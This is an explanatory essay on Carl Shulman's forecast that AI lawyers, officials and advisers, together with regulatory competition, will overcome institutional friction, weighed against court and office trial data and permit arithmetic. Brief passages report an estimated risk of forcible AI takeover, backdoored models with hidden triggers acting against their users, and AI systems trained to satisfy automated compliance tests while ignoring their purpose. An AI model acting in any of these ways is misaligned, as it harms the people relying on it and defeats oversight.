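# Carl Shulman's case that AI will speed up government and legal institutions

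## What Shulman argued, and the picture of AI behind it

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who studies how advanced AI would affect economies, governments and the balance of power between states. In two pairs of podcast interviews, from 2023 and 2024, he described a future in which AI does almost all work and the world economy doubles in well under a year, compared with about fifteen years now. He does not expect institutions to hold back this growth for long. A common objection is that they would never allow such fast growth, because officials have to grant permits, regulators have to approve products and courts have to hear disputes, which all takes time. In Shulman's account, AI does much of the legal and official work, human decision-makers approve what AI has prepared, and states loosen their rules for fear of falling behind their rivals.

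Institutional friction is the way laws, procedures, approvals and official caution slow what people or firms want to do. When the work around it speeds up, friction can become a bottleneck, the slowest necessary step, which limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. An institution's speed can be measured by throughput, the number of cases, permits, rules or judgments it completes in a given time, or by delay, the time one case takes from filing to decision. Delay is what matters to a firm that wants to build one factory, and it can rise even while throughput rises. A planning office that goes from 500 decisions a month to 1,000 has doubled its throughput, but if developers now file 2,000 applications a month, the queue grows and each of them waits longer.

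### Shulman and the four interviews

Shulman studied philosophy at the University of Toronto and at Harvard, then law at New York University. In 2023 he was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and global health, and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He keeps a low profile, and much of his influence has come through conversation. He has also written papers with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the moral claims of digital minds. *Racing to the precipice*, written with Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, models competition between AI developers.

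The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released the first pair of interviews in June 2023. *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* covers how AI could speed up its own development and then spread into industry. *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* covers how AI might seize power, and how rivalry between states could make that more likely. The second pair comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The host and producer, Wiblin and Harris (2024), released *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* on 27 June 2024 and *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* on 5 July. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do whatever people can do.

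Shulman made his case about institutions mostly in the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. In the first 2023 part, he does not mention AI lawyers, AI officials or regulators. In the second, he tells Patel about an AI that serves as someone's lawyer, but it is there to protect one person inside a legal system too complicated for any human to follow. He also says in that conversation that he wants governments to use regulation to stop AI companies from racing each other. The claim that AI would help people through paperwork and staff the bureaucracy comes from an exchange that starts 78 minutes into the first 80,000 Hours part. His remark that human bosses and politicians would sign off on what AI advisers prepare comes about a hundred minutes later. In the second 80,000 Hours part, he gives his general reason for expecting AI to change government, which is that politicians, officials and voters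 do cognitive work, where he expects AI to make the most difference.

### The input-output argument

Shulman's case rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does the work of improving AI, so that each improvement comes faster than the last. His argument for it starts from the fact that computer chips get harder to improve, with each doubling of computing power per dollar taking more research than the one before. Some people conclude from this same fact that progress will peter out.

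Shulman asks how fast the difficulty rises. He first made a version of this calculation about ten years earlier at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mostly with data from Intel and other large chipmakers. For Patel he used figures from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an economics paper. Over the period it studied, computing power per dollar rose about a millionfold, while the research labour needed to sustain that growth rose 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of output for a little over four doublings of labour, or between four and five doublings of output for each doubling of labour.

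At the historical ratio, each doubling of computing power takes only about 16% more work than the one before. This does not lead to explosive growth while people do the research, because better chips do not produce more engineers. Once AI can do an engineer's job, however, twice as much computing power can run twice as many AI workers. With twice the workers and 1.16 times the work, each doubling takes 58% as long as the one before.

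He makes the same argument about software. In 2023 he thought software progress was doubling the effective computing power available to AI roughly every eight months, and he guessed that each doubling would take 25 to 35% more effort than the last. If AI did all the research and the figure were 30%, successive doublings would take 8, 5.2, 3.4 and 2.2 months. The doublings end when nobody can get more out of the existing hardware.

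Shulman argues that the loop can start once AI contributes about as much as humans do, raising researchers' productivity by 50 to 100%. AI can reach that threshold without matching people at everything. He contrasts this with the fax machine, which may have made office work 0.1% more productive and did not start such a loop.

Patel's main doubt was that a handful of exceptional researchers make most of the breakthroughs, so automating everyone else's tasks would gain little. Shulman thought there was a lot of truth in this. He answered that AI research also involves a great deal of engineering and experiment, and that AI can do some useful things on a scale no laboratory could pay people for, such as writing a billion practice problems for the next model. If the bottlenecks are strong, more of the gain would arrive late, when AI can do the hardest parts too. That seems a fair reply about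 research. But Shulman also said that his whole argument holds only as far as AI can supply the inputs that progress needs, because any input it cannot supply eventually becomes the bottleneck. Legal permission is an obvious example of an input that AI may be unable to supply.

### Software first, factories afterwards

How much permission matters depends on what AI is used to build. Shulman expects software to improve faster than hardware at first. A better algorithm can run immediately on every processor a company already has, while a better chip design improves only chips made afterwards, the first of which take months to arrive. The early gains would therefore come inside existing data centres, from work such as improving training methods, which doesn't need planning permission.

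The law can still affect this work through rules on AI development itself. Shulman described one such regime to Patel, in which a company could not deploy a training run much larger than earlier ones without a government safety inspection. But institutions may act too late to slow progress in the software phase. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that governments would have a hard time responding if AI capabilities came to double every three months, or every month, and that a system for tracking AI chips would take years to set up.

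The industrial phase is different because AI has to work with land, metal and electricity. In 2023 manufacturers produced hundreds of thousands of industrial robots and more than 60 million cars. Shulman suggested to Patel that car plants could switch to making robots, as American factories switched to making weapons in the Second World War, and that the same mass of machinery would come to about a billion human-sized robots a year. Until those robots existed, people would do the physical work. A worker with no training could wear a headset and a smartphone and follow an AI's instructions.

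He bases his estimates of how fast this could go on payback times. An advanced AI chip cost about $30,000 when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. If it could do work worth $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, less than two weeks of continuous running. He concedes that rapid expansion costs more than this suggests. A factory normally pays for itself over about ten years, and if it had to do so in one, its capital cost per unit of output would rise about tenfold. He expects mass production, better technology and the disappearance of most wage costs to make up for this. In 2023 he concluded that the stock of robots would double in less than a year at first, and later in a few months.

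That estimate covers materials, energy, machine time and the cost of buildings, but makes no allowance for permits, environmental reviews or lawsuits. If a plant could copy itself in six months but a new site took three years to approve, the approval would determine the rate of growth. So this is the phase in which institutions can obstruct growth, and most of what Shulman says about institutions concerns it.

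### The objection, and his reply step by step

Rob Wiblin, the host at 80,000 Hours, said that growth on this scale might require thousands of new nuclear plants every couple of months, while the world struggles to build a dozen a year. Shulman added that rich countries legally restrict the building of homes, factories and power plants. In New York and San Francisco, those limits have pushed the price of housing to several times what it costs to build. Nuclear power is the standard example of a whole technology held back by regulation. In Shulman's view, it was already much safer than fossil fuels when regulators imposed safety requirements that made it too expensive to compete in most places. If voters and officials were willing to give up cheap housing and clean electricity, they might give up this growth too.

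His reply is scattered over several answers. Put in order, it runs:

1. AI will be able to do every job that a human can learn. Shulman names management, marketing and entrepreneurship, and the same reasoning covers law and public administration.
2. Labour then stops limiting growth. Firms can copy AI workers and build robots, so industry can double within a year or less, until it runs short of natural resources.
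3. A government that allows this on its territory stands to gain far more than it would from permitting ordinary construction. Incomes could rise a hundredfold, and military dominance might follow.
4. With that much on offer, at least one suitable place will become a regulatory haven, a jurisdiction that permits an activity which others restrict, and so attracts it.
5. One haven, or a few, can get the expansion going. It can spread to trading partners, to the oceans and into space, and stricter states will come under pressure to change their rules as they see the wealth and fear the military gap.
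6. AI also makes the remaining rules easier to live with, by working as lawyers, officials and advisers. Where the law reserves a decision for a person, that person can rubber-stamp it, which means formally approving a decision that someone or something else has in effect made.
7. So restrictions on building in today's rich countries are not a good reason to expect that the expansion will not happen.

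The steps about havens and changing rules concern the industrial phase. AI lawyers and officials could be useful in both phases, but Shulman mentions them when discussing construction. He uses the point about rubber-stamping to answer a separate worry, that firms would be slow to hand decisions to AI, and that point applies to software companies as much as to builders. Military rivalry is also a factor in both phases, though his scenarios are mostly about who has the larger robot industry and therefore the larger army.

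Shulman mentions cheap AI lawyers and bureaucrats, but he says that "the central argument" is competition between jurisdictions. It seems right to treat AI help with governance as a supporting point. An AI lawyer can speed up the paperwork for a power station that the law permits, but if the law forbids the station, someone has to change the law, and competition gives them a reason to. Even if governments refused to use AI for official work, the argument from competition would still hold, though the stricter countries would probably take longer to adapt.

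Shulman treats the premise that AI can do every human job as a condition of his argument. He told 80,000 Hours that capable economists had often rejected explosive growth because they tacitly assumed AI would fail at many jobs, and that some changed their views considerably once they took the hypothetical seriously. Their usual objection is the Baumol effect, in which the parts of an economy with little productivity growth take up a growing share of it and slow overall growth. If AI could do every job, most candidates for the slow part would disappear, but legal barriers would remain. Shulman acknowledges that bans on AI or robots could partly fit the same pattern, since an AI might be able to do an inspector's job and still have no authority to do it. The case therefore depends heavily on its steps about competition.

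Shulman also does not say how long it would take for success in a haven to encourage the change he expects elsewhere. His forecast could still eventually come true if a large country held out for a decade, but people who ask whether institutions will slow things down are asking mainly about delays like that.

### What he expects and what he would prefer

Shulman offers all this as a forecast, and in 2024 he said it was more likely than not that such a transition would happen, or clearly begin, within twenty years. He does not recommend going as fast as possible. In 2023 he told Patel that he put the risk of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. He saw no reason apart from competition to go through an intelligence explosion in a few months when it could take a couple of years, and he thought a year or two of delay well worth it if that averted a 10% risk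 of catastrophe. He told 80,000 Hours that even someone strongly in favour of growth might be content with an economy that doubled every year instead of every month.

Shulman also does not support AI companies voluntarily pausing early. In the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, he argues that a pause would do much more good later, when AI is automating its own development and the evidence of danger is plain. Having two years instead of two months for safety work could then make an enormous difference, and a company that had already paused might not be able to do so again.

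## AI as lawyers, officials and advisers

Shulman argues that AI can do much of the work of government and legal institutions. He told 80,000 Hours that "unlimited cheap lawyers makes it easier to navigate horrible paperwork", and he expects similar benefits from AI officials and advisers, because governing is largely cognitive work. For example, an official reads an application, compares it with the rules, weighs the evidence and writes a decision.

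Shulman did not spell out the steps, but a company that wants to build a power station might use AI to work out which permits it needs, draft the environmental statement and answer the agency's questions the same day. The agency's AI could look for gaps in the application, check the calculations and draft a decision with reasons. Both would speed up the case under the existing rules, while AI advisers could help to change the rules. A minister's adviser might go through thousands of past cases and find that most of the delay comes from one office or one rule, and voters' advisers might tell them what the delay adds to their electricity bills.

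### The COVID-19 example

Shulman's longest illustration of AI as an adviser comes in the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, where he went through the COVID-19 pandemic from start to finish and described what trustworthy AI advice would have changed.

The Covid-19 pandemic cost more than $10 trillion, so Shulman thought that even $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worth spending. Better surveillance could have identified the new pathogen when the first patients came into hospitals in Wuhan. Local officials there may have held back bad news because a panic could have hurt their careers. An AI working for the central government could have read all the local reports and newspapers and worked out what was happening. The local officials' own AI advisers could have recommended raising the alarm, and an official who followed that advice would have had some protection from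 blame.

His next example was testing in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, stopped others from testing while it developed its own test, which turned out to be faulty and late. Shulman imagined that AI advisers trusted by the country's leaders would forecast how the pandemic would damage the leaders' chances of re-election and recommend overruling the CDC.

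Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for mass production of vaccines in advance, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thought spending at least ten times as much would have been worth it. European governments haggled over prices and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Part of the problem was that politicians would look foolish if they paid for a vaccine that failed. If everyone could see that a trusted AI recommended the purchase, politicians could cite its advice, and ignoring it would become riskier than following it.

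Shulman thinks challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have brought distribution forward by months. An AI adviser would have warned the president that the trials would be delayed by quibbling over which version of the virus to use, and by commissions going home for the weekend when they could have decided three days earlier. It would also have said which official to replace or which regulation to cancel.

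AI adds some labour in this example, mainly by reading reports, tracing contacts and following a policy through every office that has to carry it out. But most of the time saved comes from better judgement at the top, or from officials having less to fear. A commission that stops work on Friday may already have all the staff it needs, but it won't meet on Saturday unless someone with authority wants it to. The example therefore supports the claim about advisers more than the claim about cheap lawyers and bureaucrats.

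Shulman also chose his examples knowing how the pandemic turned out. He answers that people who understood vaccines well already tended to believe that development could go much faster than in the past. Leaders and voters could not easily tell which experts to believe, and he expects AI to help with that.

### Trust and power

Rob Wiblin put several sceptical arguments to Shulman, including that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, which shows that skill makes a difference.

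Wiblin also doubted that people would believe an AI with an excellent record, since they often trust the wrong sources now. Shulman answered that a few powerful people could change a lot without persuading everyone else. The leaders of the United States or China could have allies build their AI, or at least audit it. With AI, a president who wanted faster vaccines would also have enough trusted experts to send into every office where work had stalled.

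Leaders, and everyone else, still need a way to know that the advice is honest. Shulman's example was someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that made it. He suggested that computer scientists on the left and the right could each train a model to make accurate predictions, then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find what it represents as true. If the results matched, a voter who could not check them would have good reason to believe them. He thinks the agreement about dinosaurs among scientists of many religions persuades people in a similar way.

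He expects this to be fairly easy once the technology is mature and much harder early on. A country that is behind in AI may be unable to check the leader's system, and a hidden trigger could make a model act against the country using it. This complicates a forecast about speed, because governments would have to start relying on AI advice during that early period. He thinks AI could make public understanding much better or much worse, but his best guess is that it will be hugely beneficial.

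Wiblin's objection about power seems harder to answer. He asked whether an opposition party would just ask its own advisers how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman said that many people would find this appalling, and that the tactic works only when voters blame the wrong side. If even 5% of voters took reliable advice about who was responsible and switched their votes, obstruction could badly damage the party's chances of winning. That is plausible for a pandemic, when almost everyone wants the delay to end. But a homeowner who objects to a tower next door may understand the consequences and still want the delay, and good AI advice would help that person object more effectively.

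### Measured gains in courts and offices

Trials reported in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much AI adds to an institution's capacity. The largest in a court system took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant designed for Pakistani trial courts, and training in how to use it. The second received AI access and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. According to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), AI access combined with training in its use raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments.

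The test took place under difficult conditions. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending at the end of 2024. The judges had no support staff, and only about a quarter had ever used a large language model, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. The tool ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so newer models could probably do more. The 6.3% gain is in throughput, and delays may not fall by the same percentage.

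Gains on a single task can be much larger. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. Court staff review up to 30,000 requests for judgment a year, spending about four minutes on each to verify more than a dozen requirements. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with an AI assistant took 25.9% less time per requirement on average and were 6.0% more accurate. At that speed, a reviewer could check about a third more cases in the same time. However, the students had more time and resources than the court's staff.

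Better checking can also slow a case down. The same researchers audited 188 debt cases in which the court had already granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, while 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. A more careful court would have sent many of those cases back. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence, which would take more work. An institution can spend the time AI saves on doing its job more thoroughly, which may well be good for debtors but does not make the court faster.

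The evidence from offices is weaker. The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave 20,000 employees an AI assistant for drafting, summarising and searching, for three months in late 2024. Users reported saving 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no formal comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions, in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues without the tool and estimated that it saved 19 minutes a day. The comparison makes this evidence stronger, but the department did not assign licences at random and relied on staff's own reports of their time. It also left out frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, whose speed the public would notice most.

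The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is less encouraging. It found small time savings on most tasks and no evidence that these had made the department more productive. Staff kept diaries for a week, and the evaluators counted time as lost when someone discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was available. The evidence on productivity was thin, however, because only 32% of participants returned diaries and the evaluators interviewed only six colleagues outside the pilot. The savings in all three trials may be real, but none of the trials shows whether anyone received a decision sooner.

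One of the largest speedups comes from planning, where councils must summarise public responses to their proposals. The planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire tested PlanAI, a tool the University of Liverpool built for it. PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a job that took 18.5 hours by hand, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026). That is about 70 times faster, but it saved only two or three working days in total. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that later pilots with other authorities found the tool most useful for large volumes of responses, with planning officers still checking its work.

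### When the other side has the same tools

All these gains assume the amount of work stays the same. But Shulman's unlimited cheap AI lawyers would be available to everyone, including people who have weak claims or want to stop a project. The effect on delay depends on whether capacity grows faster than filings.

A simple queue illustrates this. Suppose that cases arrive at random at an office with one desk, which handles them one at a time, and that the time each case needs also varies at random. If capacity and filings are both measured in cases per month, the average delay in months is

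average delay = 1 / (capacity − filings)

| Capacity per month | Filings per month | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 month |
| 20 | 18 | half a month |
| 20 | 19.5 | 2 months |
| 20 | more than 20 | the backlog grows without limit |

With 19.5 filings a month, the office decides more than twice as many cases as it did at the start, but each applicant waits twice as long. When an office is nearly full, small changes in capacity or filings greatly affect the delay. A 6.3% gain like the one in Pakistan would raise capacity from 10 to 10.63 cases a month and cut the delay from a month to about 0.6 months. If filings then rose by 7%, from 9 to 9.63 a month, the delay would return to a month.

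Filings are already rising by more than that in some places. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In fiscal year 2025 the share reached 16.8%, and the number of such cases rose to 41,490, from an average of about 23,200 a year. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases were also generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first six months than before AI. Each entry, such as a motion or an order, takes up some of the court's time.

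So far this has not slowed the cases. Shah and Levy found that about the same share ended within 180 days as before the pandemic, so the courts absorbed the extra work. This counts against the idea that easy-to-produce filings quickly overwhelm an institution. But the sharp rise in docket entries began only in 2025, and there may be a limit to how much more work the same number of judges can absorb.

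Many of the new complaints also seem to fail early. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used textual features to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to write. These contained more citations than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Even failed claims can be expensive for the other side. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that employers' lawyers are dealing with 49% more employment suits from people representing themselves.

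AI seems likely to be a large part of the reason for the increase, although nobody has proved this and Shah and Levy do not claim to have done so. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for neglecting the economy, relying on AI-detection software and treating people without lawyers as a burden. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that filings by people without lawyers also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. The recent rise is several times larger, and it is concentrated in cases where writing the complaint is most of the work and nearly absent in fields such as patents.

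The same thing is happening in British planning offices, where people use AI to try to stop projects. One service charges £45 for what it calls policy-backed objections, and its co-founder says it "levels the playing field" for residents who cannot afford a consultant, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester. Longwall describes in *How AI is slowing down the planning system* a resident who sent more than 500 apparently AI-written emails about a housing scheme, along with a 160-page report full of errors. Some objections cite court cases that do not exist, according to Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025), and officers have to spend time checking them.

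There is little direct evidence yet on planning delays. Peters reports that one council, Telford and Wrekin, received 6% more freedom of information requests in a year and that its response rates dipped.

Shulman would probably reply that an agency's AI can read 1,588 objections almost as easily as 16, and the Cambridge trial supports this. Some councils are moving this way. The government has announced a trial of a Google-built tool for processing applications, and the RICS Land Journal notes that the tool was also presented as an answer to AI-written objections. Council representatives disagree about how well this will work. Sarbjit Bakhshi of the London Office of Technology and Innovation told Peters that costs need not rise if councils use AI agents too. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said that using AI to respond does not necessarily work, and that councils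 are considering word limits or asking residents to explain their complaints aloud.

Shulman seems right that AI will speed up officials' reading and drafting in the long run. If AI can do every official's job, an agency can add AI workers as fast as the public submits AI-written filings. Problems are more likely before then, because residents can start using chatbots immediately, while a council has to choose a system, connect it to its records and decide who checks the results. Delays could therefore get worse for some years before they improve.

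### The cost of following the rules

Lawmakers may also respond to cheap legal work by requiring more of it. *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) discusses a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, two researchers in AI law, to use AI to comply with regulation, mainly of AI companies. Frazier says that updating a privacy policy can cost a startup about $5,000 in legal fees, out of a budget that is typically around $55,000 a month. AI could compile required reports, run safety tests and disclose incidents at a cost that even small firms could afford.

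They propose "automatability triggers", under which a new rule takes effect only once cheap tools exist for complying with it. This would fit Shulman's picture, because a regulator could demand more information without delaying firms. But it removes a reason for regulators to show restraint. When Alan Rozenshtein, the host, raised the idea of regulating every developer, Frazier answered that if compliance cost almost nothing, there would be little reason not to. Rules that seem harmless because a machine fills in the forms could still leave the agency with more submissions to assess.

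Rozenshtein also worried that companies would train their systems to satisfy the automated test while ignoring its purpose. Frazier replied that they would gain nothing by this, since AI would only be doing background reporting that carries no reward. That answer is reasonable for routine disclosures but much less convincing for permits, where a company that passes the test is allowed to build. An agency would then need its own way to check, and the time spent checking would add to the delay.

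O'Keefe accepts that some requirements cannot be automated at all, such as rules that people must test a system by trying to make it misbehave, or that a company must wait six months before releasing it.

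## Human approval, legal duties and fixed waiting times

More AI labour does not shorten a fixed six-month waiting period. Where the law requires a person to make a decision, preparing cases faster may only lengthen the queue for that person's decision. These steps could delay the expansion Shulman expects even if AI did all the other legal and official work.

### Signing what AI prepares

In the first part of the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin suggested that companies might keep human chief executives long after AI could do the job better, and that these executives would slow everything else down. Shulman answered that management is one of the most profitable places to use AI, and that firms which refused might go bankrupt. If the law required a human decision, someone would "rubber stamp the decisions that are fed to them by their AI advisors". Chief executives and politicians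 already sign memos that their subordinates wrote. If such a requirement badly hurt productivity, he expected it to come under pressure for the same reasons that firms adopted AI.

A year earlier, in the second interview with Patel, Shulman had described people playing a larger part. They might not understand the law or the technology in detail, but AI could summarise their options and they would keep the final authority, much as a president has authority over science policy without understanding most of the sciences. His example was a government choosing software too complicated for anyone to follow. AI could tell officials that the software costs more to run but makes losing data less likely, and they could decide whether that was worth it. Patel thought this might be more like explaining a negotiation to a chimpanzee. Shulman replied that people can understand almost everything they care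 about, provided the AI is really trying to help them.

An official who reads a summary, asks about the alternatives and sometimes says no will take longer than one who just signs. Los Angeles court staff spend about four minutes on each of up to 30,000 requests a year, or up to about 2,000 hours in total, roughly one full-time job. If they signed each request in ten seconds, they would need about 83 hours but would not be checking anything.

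Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that the speed of judges, lawyers and clients limits how much AI can speed up legal work unless people give up their involvement in it. If AI produces a flood of legal work, they expect judges either to take longer or to delegate more to assistants, which would make decisions worse. Shulman's forecast is close to the second outcome, and it could hold even if rubber-stamping is bad practice, as long as institutions tolerate it.

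### Whether a signature is enough

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, doubts that intelligence is the economy's main shortage. In *Human-by-Law* (2026), he points out that around a fifth of jobs require formal certification, and that many other rules require a human to be present, make the decision or take responsibility. American freight trains must carry two crew members, while European countries have moved to one. Airliners need a pilot and a copilot even when automated systems do much of the flying. Doctors must make the final diagnosis, and company officers must certify regulatory filings. A federal court in North Carolina upheld a restriction on drone operators, ruling that their maps and models counted as surveying, which requires a state licence.

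Legislators are adding to these rules. Rhode Island requires one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts, and Rinehart counts seven states that in the past year passed laws requiring human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement.

Many of these rules add more cost than delay. A second crew member does not slow a train down, and a licensed surveyor could sign a map that AI made. Shulman's answer works fairly well for such cases. It works less well where licensed people are scarce or liable for mistakes. A surveyor who could lose a licence over a bad map has good reason to check it properly.

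Licensing rules can also prevent AI from giving help. Curl and his co-authors describe Upsolve, a non-profit that trained volunteers to help people fill in New York's form for answering debt-collection lawsuits. New York forbids non-lawyers from giving legal advice. A federal judge blocked the state from applying that rule to Upsolve, but an appeals court overturned the decision, and the rule could also apply to a chatbot offering the same help. LegalZoom, a company that automates legal documents, faced lawsuits over similar rules in 2011 and 2024. It has compensated customers and changed how it operates, so the rules have made automated legal help more expensive and risky but haven't stopped it.

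Long before AI, courts had to decide how much of a decision an official can delegate. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about fees at a livestock market, the US Supreme Court held that subordinates could take and analyse the evidence, but that the official who made the decision had to consider it. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not question the official about how he had reached his decision. An official who merely signed an AI's draft might therefore be breaking the law, but a challenger would have trouble proving it. The challenger could still attack the written reasons, and could use AI to help find mistakes in them.

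European law is stricter about rubber-stamping. It restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA could itself count as such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Having a bank employee sign off would therefore not necessarily avoid the restriction.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". But it lets organisations automate most decisions that do not use sensitive data such as health records, as long as people can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Only contested cases have to wait for a person. Britain has loosened its rules, much as Shulman would predict, but the seven American states have tightened theirs.

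### A permit that takes two years

Suppose that a permit for a power station takes 24 months, of which analysis takes 16 and fixed periods for public notice and appeals take 8. If AI makes the analysis *s* times faster, then

total months = 16 / *s* + 8

| Speed of analysis | Total with 8 fixed months | Total with 2 fixed months |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 24 | 18 |
| 10 times faster | 9.6 | 3.6 |
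| 100 times faster | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Instant | 8 | 2 |

Making the analysis ten times faster saves more than 14 months, but a further tenfold speedup saves only about six weeks. Even instant analysis cannot make the whole process more than three times faster unless the law changes. After these speedups, a legislature would save far more time by cutting the fixed periods to two months than any further improvement in AI could.

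A fixed wait delays projects, but it does not have to reduce the rate of approvals, because a company can apply for a hundred sites at once. If industry doubled every six months, it would be about two and a half times as large by the end of an eight-month wait. If companies applied for that much capacity in advance, the expansion would start eight months late but grow just as fast. Applying in advance would be harder if designs kept changing and each new one needed its own permit.

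### Steps that need calendar time

Shulman conceded that a process could limit growth if it takes a fixed time however many workers are available. Pregnancy takes about nine months, for example, and human populations can grow by only about 4% a year through ordinary reproduction. That limit hardly mattered when technology took a thousand years to double, but it would matter greatly if technology doubled every month. A factory might also depend on a crystal that takes a fixed number of days to grow. Shulman said he had not found a good example of a step that would stop fast growth, and invited suggestions. Laboratories can run many experiments at once and replace some of them with simulations, and he thought companies could change software or reorganise a production line quickly.

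But he was talking about physical production and research, and legal waiting periods seem like better candidates. A notice period gives people time to hear about a proposal, discuss it and respond. AI can draft an objection in minutes, but the neighbours still have to find out about the power station and decide what they think. A legislature could shorten the period if it thought AI advisers helped people respond faster. How long an appeal takes depends partly on filing deadlines, which lawmakers can also change, and partly on how long judges need to read and think. Lawmakers can limit the grounds for appeal too, but constitutional rights to a hearing may restrict how much.

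Clinical follow-up is harder to shorten. If a drug is supposed to prevent a disease from returning for five years, researchers need five years to observe whether it does. A regulator could approve the drug on early results and require the company to finish the study later, which would bring the drug to patients sooner but with less evidence. Shulman accepts that waiting 80 years to see how a human brain develops would be a restriction, and suggests instead studying people who are already alive, laboratory-grown tissue and computer simulations. Waits like these could slow medicine considerably without holding back power stations, chips or robots.

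Elections could delay a change in the law. If the governing party wants to keep a ban on new power stations, its opponents may have to wait years for the next election. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that finding a new leader can take months or years, and that countries can spend years negotiating new institutions and treaties. They think superintelligence might not speed up these processes very much.

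But growth that is already legal can go ahead without a vote. Shulman warns that AI could go from having little military importance to controlling almost all military power "within one election cycle". He would add some approvals because he thinks the transition could otherwise be too fast for people to oversee. He wants legislatures to pass rules in advance, perhaps requiring a supermajority to approve how developers train the most advanced systems, and he wants supreme courts to be able to hear disputes immediately.

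### How much a slow sector can hold back

Many economists expect slow parts of the economy to limit growth through the Baumol effect. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI made writing 100 times faster but did nothing for construction, the economy might only double in size, because more essays would be a poor substitute for buildings. Similarly, food used to take up most of people's income, but it is now so cheap that improvements in farming add much less to growth than they once did.

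Shulman accepts that the effect exists but thinks it would take enormous growth before a small sector dominated the economy. If something AI could not improve grew from 1% to 99% of the economy while output of everything else rose a thousandfold or more, people would already be vastly richer. He says it would tightly limit growth only if people cared about nothing but, for example, time with the original *Mona Lisa*, and would not give up an hour of it for a palace the size of a planet. He adds that people became far richer after the Industrial Revolution even though farming shrank as a share of the economy.

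He recommended a paper that puts numbers on this argument. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider an economy in which only people can do a share *f* of the tasks. They assume that AI is practically unlimited at everything else, and that everyone whose job it takes moves into the remaining work. Total output is then multiplied by

*f* ^ ((1 − ρ) / ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that describes how well one task can substitute for another, and a lower ρ means they substitute less well. If people keep 10% of tasks and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. If they keep 25% and ρ is −2, it rises only eightfold. Economists often call growth explosive when it reaches 30% a year, and an eightfold rise at that rate takes about eight years. If the same rise took twenty years, growth would average about 11%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider those values unfavourable, but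 they accept that growth might not become explosive if the values were correct.

When tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, the formula becomes 1/*f*. This applies to the two-year permit, because more analysis cannot replace a notice period. A third of the time is fixed, so the gain is at most threefold.

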